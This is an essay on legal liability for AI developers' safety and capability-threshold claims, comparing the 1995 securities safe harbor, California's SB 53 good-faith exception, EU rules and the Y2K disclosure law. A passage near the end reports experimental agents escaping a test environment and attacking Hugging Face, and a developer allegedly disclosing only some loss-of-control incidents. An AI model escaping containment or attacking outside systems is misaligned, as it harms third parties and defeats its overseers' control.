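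A safety claim can mislead in much the same way as Omnicare's legal opinion. In 2019, a dam belonging to the Brazilian mining company Vale collapsed and killed 270 people. Vale had told investors that its dams were in an "impeccable" state. According to the SEC, Vale had calculated the probability of a collapse, estimated that one would kill 240 people, and knew that the risk was unacceptable by international standards. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle the SEC's case. The safe harbor would not have protected Vale, because the SEC brought the case and some of the disputed claims were about the dams' present condition.

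In *ESG Securities Fraud*, Park argues that courts should impose liability for misstating such a risk only if the company could calculate a meaningful probability. If nobody could, Park reasons, managers knew nothing important about the risk that investors did not. This test gives companies a reason not to calculate their risks. Park acknowledges this but thinks investors and regulators put too much pressure on public companies for them to avoid doing the calculations. That reply is less convincing for a new kind of risk, where investors may not know what calculation to ask for.

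### Boilerplate and the fear of silence

The main criticism of the safe harbor is that companies can protect forecasts they doubt by attaching a standard list of warnings. The statute joins the two routes with "or", and Fletcher's court reads them as alternatives. Taken literally, this lets an executive who knows a forecast is false avoid private liability if the warnings are good enough. Courts already disagreed about this by 2007, when a lawyer at the law firm Paul Weiss reviewed their rulings.

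Generic warnings have also made company reports longer. In a speech in February 2026, Atkins called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) summarizes the complaint: companies list every general hazard, from wars to natural disasters, to claim the protection of the safe harbor and the bespeaks caution doctrine. Yet Atkins wants more protection. The D&O Diary's *SEC Chair Atkins Proposed Further Securities Litigation and Disclosure Reform* (2026) reports that he suggested another safe harbor, for disclosures about widely publicized events.

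Defenders of the safe harbor reply that companies would say less without it. The best-known study of its early effects, Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson's *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (2001), supports them. It examined 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies and found that after the Act, more of them published forecasts and the average number of forecasts per company rose. The increase was larger among companies at greater risk of a lawsuit, which suggests that the Act was part of the cause, although the boom of the late 1990s also gave managers plenty of good news to predict. The scarcity of public projections in IPOs, which Rose describes, also supports their argument.

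Small reductions in protection may matter less. In 2004, an appeals court ruled in *Asher v. Baxter* that investors could seek internal documents to check whether a company had warned of the main risks it faced at the time. Some commentators predicted that companies would stop making forecasts, but the Paul Weiss review concluded three years later that courts had not read the decision broadly and that fears for the safe harbor had not come true. In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court also doubted that liability for misleading opinions would silence companies, because companies need to persuade people to buy their shares.

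The warning route lets honest forecasters win early. Without it, an honest company could still win in the end, because investors cannot prove that it knew a forecast was false. But it might first spend millions of dollars producing emails and preparing for trial, or settle to avoid the expense. The same early dismissal can prevent investors from finding the email that shows an executive knew a forecast was false. Denying protection to knowingly false forecasts would therefore help only investors who already had evidence of that knowledge, unless the rule also gave them earlier access to company records.

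### Why credit ratings have no safe harbor

After credit rating agencies gave their highest grades to many mortgage securities that collapsed in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, Congress used the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to exclude their statements from the Securities Exchange Act's safe harbor for forward-looking statements. A credit rating would otherwise seem to fit the definition, since it is an expert's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, and an agency that a borrower pays for a rating resembles the outside reviewers the 1995 Act protects. Dodd-Frank also made the agencies subject to the Exchange Act's enforcement and penalty provisions on the same terms as accounting firms and securities analysts.

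Under the standard Congress set for credit rating agencies, an investor seeking damages for fraud can meet the state-of-mind requirement by alleging facts that strongly suggest the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the facts behind its rating or to verify them with independent sources. An agency is not liable merely because a rating proved too high. As in *Omnicare*, liability depends largely on how the speaker reached the opinion.

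Under another part of the Act, rating agencies that consented to the use of their ratings in registration statements faced the stricter liability that applies to experts named there. The large agencies refused consent. SEC rules at the time required publicly offered securities backed by loans to disclose any rating that was a condition of their sale, so new offerings stalled. Within days, SEC staff agreed to let companies leave the ratings out, and later extended that permission indefinitely. The agencies continued to publish ratings outside the registration statements, where they did not face this stricter liability.

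Greater liability also did not clearly make ratings better. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Act and found no evidence that they had become more accurate. Agencies gave lower ratings and more often warned of defaults that did not happen, and bond and share prices reacted less to their downgrades. An agency that fears lawsuits over high ratings can protect itself by rating all borrowers lower, but investors then find it harder to tell which ones are likely to default.

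## Whether AI law protects good-faith risk claims

The 1995 safe harbor protects statements about the future, but most threshold claims are about the present. "The model is below our threshold" describes what a finished set of weights can do today, even though nobody can fully measure it. A court would probably treat that sentence as a present fact or an opinion about one, so the safe harbor would not clearly cover it. By contrast, "We expect no significant uplift" sounds more like a forecast.

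### Five sentences from a system card

The table sorts five sentences typical of system cards. It applies to a hypothetical investor lawsuit against a developer whose shares already trade publicly, because the safe harbor covers only companies that file regular reports with the SEC.

| Sentence | Time it describes | Likely treatment under the 1995 Act |
|---|---|---|
| "The model scored 34% on our cyberattack tasks." | Past | Statement of fact, not protected |
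| "The model has not reached our biology threshold." | Present | Not protected; if it is an opinion, the *Omnicare* test applies |
| "We expect no significant uplift for novices." | Future, but dependent on present ability | Possibly protected |
| "We will add safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the threshold." | Future | Probably protected, as a plan for the company's products |
| "The model is well below the threshold, and we expect its successor to be too." | Both | A court would divide it, and only the second half might be protected |

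The third sentence is the hardest to classify. It predicts what strangers will manage to do with a product, which is not clearly among the projections and plans that the statute protects, although it might qualify as an assumption behind a revenue forecast. It also contains a claim about the present, because a novice's uplift depends on what the model can already do. If the developer's own tests had shown a large uplift, the word "expect" would not turn that result into a prediction.

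A developer could therefore gain some legal protection by replacing "is" with "we expect", without any new evidence. That makes the 1995 rule a poor fit for threshold claims, where the uncertainty comes more from the limits of testing than from the passage of time.

### The exception in SB 53

The nearest counterpart in AI law applies to statements in any tense. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars frontier developers from saying anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". All five sentences in the table could qualify for the exception.

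The statute's definition of catastrophic risk is too narrow to cover some threshold claims. Besides a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, it requires a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The definition easily covers a claim about biological weapons, but probably not a claim that AI has not yet doubled the pace of research. A large developer that misstated the claim about research pace might still violate the ban on misleading statements about its framework.

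The definition also settles part of the argument about baselines. It excludes risk from information that people can find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broad, general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite textbooks and websites, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that the information is available elsewhere.

Legislators added the good-faith exception late. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists it among the changes made in response to opponents' concerns after the committee first approved the bill. Other listed changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed independent audits that would have started in 2030. *California's AI Safety Law Beats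 New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying. The governor signed the bill on 29 September.

Three business groups told the committee that a $1 million fine for a paperwork error could punish "good-faith developers for technical mistakes", and they asked that developers get at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. The legislature did not add this grace period.

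Dropping the audits weakened both the bill and its good-faith exception, because whether a claim was reasonable depends on evidence that nobody outside the company has to examine before a dispute begins.

### Stricter on fault, lighter on punishment

| | 1995 safe harbor | SB 53 exception |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Investors must prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false, unless warnings already protect it | The statement must have been both honest and reasonable |
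| Warnings | One of two routes to protection | Not required |
| Who can sue | Investors; the safe harbor does not bind the SEC | Only the state attorney general can seek the penalty |
| Maximum penalty | No fixed sum; damages depend on investors' losses | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| Later corrections | The Act creates no duty to update a forecast | No express duty to correct an earlier risk claim |

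The 1995 Act can be more lenient than SB 53 toward an honest but careless developer. Suppose its managers sincerely believed that a model was harmless after one afternoon of testing. If their statement counted as a forecast, the 1995 Act would protect it, because they did not know it was false. Under SB 53 the developer would probably lose, because one afternoon is not a reasonable basis for such a claim. The developer may also have to prove that SB 53's exception applies, since California courts usually place that burden on whoever relies on an exception.

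A large developer that lost a case under SB 53 would pay little relative to its revenue. The penalty is capped at $1 million per violation, which a company with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in about every 18 minutes. By comparison, if a false statement in Anthropic's prospectus had cost buyers $1 on each of the 980 million shares, they would have lost $980 million. SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but it sets no penalty if they do.

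### What would count as reasonable

In a dispute over a threshold claim, whether a developer passes the reasonableness test would depend largely on how thoroughly it tried to elicit the model's capabilities. Suppose two developers each say in good faith that a model is below a hacking threshold, and outsiders later show that both models exceed it. One developer used a single scaffold and stopped at 2.5 million tokens per task. The other tried five scaffolds and kept raising the limit until scores stopped improving at 50 million. The second developer has a strong defense. The first would have to explain why it ignored published evidence that scores on such tasks keep rising well past 2.5 million tokens.

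A court would have no accepted standard for deciding between them. It would probably hear experts on what other developers were doing at the time, and this evidence could excuse poor testing if the whole industry tested poorly. The EU's code of practice might help as a benchmark, though it sets no numerical minimums.

The test might apply to safeguards in a case like Anthropic's "very low" rating for known biological and chemical weapons, published in February 2026 while some of its classifiers were off. Nobody has suggested publicly that the managers knew the classifiers were off, so the main issue would be whether the rating was reasonable. An attorney general could argue that it wasn't, because simply comparing two daily counts would have exposed the problem. Anthropic could reply that no standard called for that check and that "very low" was not materially different from "low", the rating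 it later thought correct. Neither rating has a published value, so a court would struggle to say how large the error was. No regulator has accused Anthropic of breaking SB 53 over this rating.

The exception is worded in the past tense, so a court would judge a claim by what the developer knew or should have known when it made the claim. If the developer later discovers that the claim was wrong but leaves it on its website, the law is unclear on whether that counts as making it again.

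### New York, Washington and Brussels

California, New York and Illinois have enacted oversight of frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by California's SB 53.

According to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), New York's amended RAISE Act explicitly prohibits materially false or misleading statements in developers' reports to the state. The amendments cut the maximum fines in the version the legislature first passed from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Only the state attorney general can sue. Because the amendments brought the Act close to California's SB 53, disputes over honest mistakes will probably raise similar questions in both states.

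The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives licensed verifiers immunity, which is separate from whether a developer's claims are true. A general federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully deceive a federal agency about a material fact, whatever the final bill provides. That law would cover a lie in a report to the Commerce Department, but not an honest mistake, however careless.

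The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a model provider that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The Act has no separate good-faith exception here, but an honest and careful mistake is neither intentional nor negligent, so the result should be close to California's. The maximum fine is far higher, at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. Because the Act also requires state-of-the-art evaluations, the Commission can penalize weak elicitation without proving that anyone made a false statement.

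The Commission promised that, for the first year, it would treat companies that signed the code of practice as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. This leniency ended in August 2026, when the Commission's power to impose fines began.

### The first complaints in California

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under the law, claiming that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required extra safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and read it as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity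 before the release. The attorney general's office gave a general reply that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

The dispute exposes a weakness in the reasonableness test. Developers write their own frameworks, and vaguer rules make it easier for them to defend a convenient reading as reasonable.

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not apply to the attack, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The state opened an investigation in September, and the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General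 Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of the month.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored its experiments closely and ran them in secure environments. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI has said that it is strengthening its safeguards.

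A developer that makes an honest mistake about risk could satisfy SB 53's good-faith exception and still face a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. The exception applies only to SB 53's own bans, and the legislature added that the Act does not limit remedies under existing law. Under the Unfair Competition Law, California courts do not require proof of intent or carelessness, only that a statement was likely to deceive the public. The developer might argue that the legislature had approved honest and reasonable statements, but the courts accept that defense only when another statute clearly permits the conduct or bars the suit.

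The penalty under the older law is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so 400 violations would equal the $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53. But a company can commit a very large number of violations by repeating a statement to many people. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

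Private groups can also use the Unfair Competition Law if they have lost money or property because of the conduct. In November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders, not damages. Plaintiffs in such a case might try to rely on a violation of SB 53, since the Act reserves only its penalty for the attorney general. As of early December 2026, no court had decided whether they can, or ruled on what the good-faith exception means.

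California is challenging OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and containment. Network logs and internal messages can show whether OpenAI watched its tests as closely as it claimed. The state would find it much harder to challenge a claim about a capability threshold, because it would first have to prove what the model could do.

### Two other kinds of safe harbor

In debates about AI law, "safe harbor" also refers to rules that protect people who test models. In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or ban people who probe their models responsibly. Such promises could make false risk claims easier to catch, but they would not protect the companies that make the claims. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and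 Consumer Protection noted, late amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, which leaves out external red-teamers and auditors.

Other proposals would limit liability for harm. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would have shielded developers from some lawsuits over mistakes made by professionals, such as doctors, who use their AI tools. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish technical information about its model and update that information within 30 days of discovering new failures. The protection would have applied to harm caused by a product, unlike SB 53's exception, which covers incorrect statements.

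### The Year 2000 precedent

Congress once passed a law specifically to protect statements about a technical risk, the Year 2000 computer problem. Many older programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Banks and hospitals needed to know whether their suppliers' systems would keep working after 31 December 1999, but suppliers' lawyers often advised them to say as little as possible, because a customer could sue over an assurance that proved wrong.

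The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which President Clinton signed in October 1998, protected almost any statement about readiness, including assessments, forecasts, repair plans and test results. It didn't matter whether the statement described the present or the future. Someone who sued over a false statement had to prove that it was material and that the speaker knew it was false, meant to deceive or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. The proof had to be clear and convincing, a higher standard than most civil cases require.

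The other protection covered written statements that a company labeled "Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure". In most private lawsuits, a customer could not use such a statement against the company to prove that the facts in it were true. If a supplier disclosed that 40 of its 200 programs had failed a test, for example, a customer would generally have to prove the failures some other way. The Act also temporarily exempted companies from antitrust law so that competitors could share information about the problem and its solutions.

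These protections did not bind government agencies enforcing the law or apply to companies' SEC filings in securities cases. A supplier still had to honor its contracts, so a customer whose system failed could sue over the failure itself. The protections for statements covered only those made up to July 2001. A separate law, the Y2K Act of 1999, limited lawsuits over the failures, mainly by giving companies up to 90 days to respond and fix a problem before most suits could proceed.

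The federal council that coordinated preparations credited the 1998 Act with making companies more willing to share information. The Act's separate effect is hard to measure because the SEC had issued detailed guidance on Year 2000 disclosures a few months earlier, and the approaching deadline gave every company a reason to ask its suppliers questions. Few serious failures followed, so courts had few chances to test the Act's protections.

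The 1998 Act shows that legislators can protect honest technical statements without shielding the speaker from liability for its products. But nothing exposes false threshold claims about AI the way the date change exposed false assurances about software. A supplier that wrongly declared its software ready in 1999 could expect its customers to find out in January, which discouraged careless statements even where the Act made lawsuits difficult.

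### Silence or careless testing

The main argument for protecting AI developers is that they may otherwise say less. Pao and colleagues, who advise companies, recommend "plain, nontechnical language" in public statements because courts are less likely to measure it against a precise definition. They also warn that every report a developer files under the new AI laws gives plaintiffs something to compare with its other statements. In the Cruise case, investors made this comparison using the company's reports to regulators about a collision. The 1998 Act restricted this use of candid disclosures as evidence, but SB 53 does not.

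SB 53's transparency reports limit how much a developer can withhold, but the required summaries can be brief. The most useful disclosures in 2026 went well beyond the legal minimum. No statute clearly required Anthropic to publish so much detail about its missing classifiers, and a cautious lawyer might advise the next company that finds such a gap to fix it quietly.

The opposite worry is that protecting good-faith claims rewards developers for not looking for risks. If only actual knowledge creates liability, a developer that runs one cheap test faces less legal risk than one that runs fifty and gets a worrying result on the last. More testing also creates emails that a plaintiff can quote. SB 53's reasonableness requirement reduces this problem because inadequate testing can also create liability.

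How much either worry matters depends on the size of the penalty. If thorough elicitation costs $2 million and the worst legal outcome is a single $1 million fine, the fine alone gives a developer little reason to test properly or to keep quiet. The EU's maximum fine, which is hundreds of millions of euros, could give it a strong reason to do both. Large developers in California probably worry more about securities and consumer protection suits, which SB 53's exception does not cover. The evidence from credit ratings suggests that greater liability can make published warnings less informative, so higher fines would not necessarily make risk claims more accurate.

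### A protection with conditions

A legislature could try to avoid both problems by making protection depend on disclosure. The following design is hypothetical and does not come from any bill or published proposal, though parts of it resemble *Omnicare* and the RISE Act. A developer would not be liable for a mistaken threshold claim if it met these conditions:

- It disclosed its elicitation effort, including the model version, scaffolds, token limits and number of attempts, and whether scores were still rising when it stopped.
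- It gave its uncertainty as a number, such as the margin below the threshold or the estimated chance that the claim was wrong.
- It corrected the claim within 30 days of learning of evidence that would materially change it.

A false description of the testing would forfeit the protection, and the developer would remain liable for harm its model caused.

The design works well for a careful developer whose claim is overturned by later developments. In the earlier example, a model scored 34% against a threshold of 50% and later reached 57% with a newly invented scaffold. If the developer had listed the scaffolds it tried and estimated a 10% chance that the model was really above the threshold, it would keep its protection by correcting the claim within a month. An honest mistake in the description could be treated the same way. For example, Anthropic misstated a token limit in its Opus 4.8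 system card and corrected the error in six days.

A slower correction would fail. Anthropic's disclosure of the classifier gap would have failed because it came about four months after the fix. Some delay was probably useful, since the company had to search millions of conversations before it could describe the consequences. A legislature could allow a short first notice followed by a fuller report, as SB 53 does for critical safety incidents.

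The careless developer is a harder case. If it admits that it used one prompt and stopped at 12%, it has disclosed everything the design requires, yet its claim is nearly worthless. Experts could see this, but many readers would notice only the conclusion. The legislature could solve the problem by keeping SB 53's reasonableness requirement and adding the disclosure conditions to it. Courts would still have to judge elicitation effort, but they could use a published description instead of one that lawyers assembled years later.

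The duty to correct gives developers a reason not to retest their models, because a developer that never retests never learns that a claim was wrong. Requiring retests at fixed intervals, such as every six months, would reduce this temptation, as would requiring developers to respond to credible results from outsiders. Developers would also be tempted to copy a standard paragraph about uncertainty into every system card, as companies have done with their warnings to investors. Requiring developers to state their uncertainty in numbers would make this harder. For claims that retests could settle, readers could eventually check whether those given a 10% chance of error turned out wrong about one time in ten.

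Full disclosure could help attackers by showing them which scaffold works best. SB 53 already allows redactions for public safety and requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years, so a regulator or licensed reviewer could see what the public could not. Either could check most of the conditions against test scripts, dated files and logs, without deciding what the model can do.

The largest practical obstacle is that developers would gain little from joining under state law alone. SB 53 already excuses honest and reasonable claims without these conditions, and its penalty is small. California could also protect developers from liability under its Unfair Competition Law, but only Congress could protect them from liability under federal securities law. Congress would have to decide whether investors should give up some of their right to sue in exchange for more informative risk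 claims.
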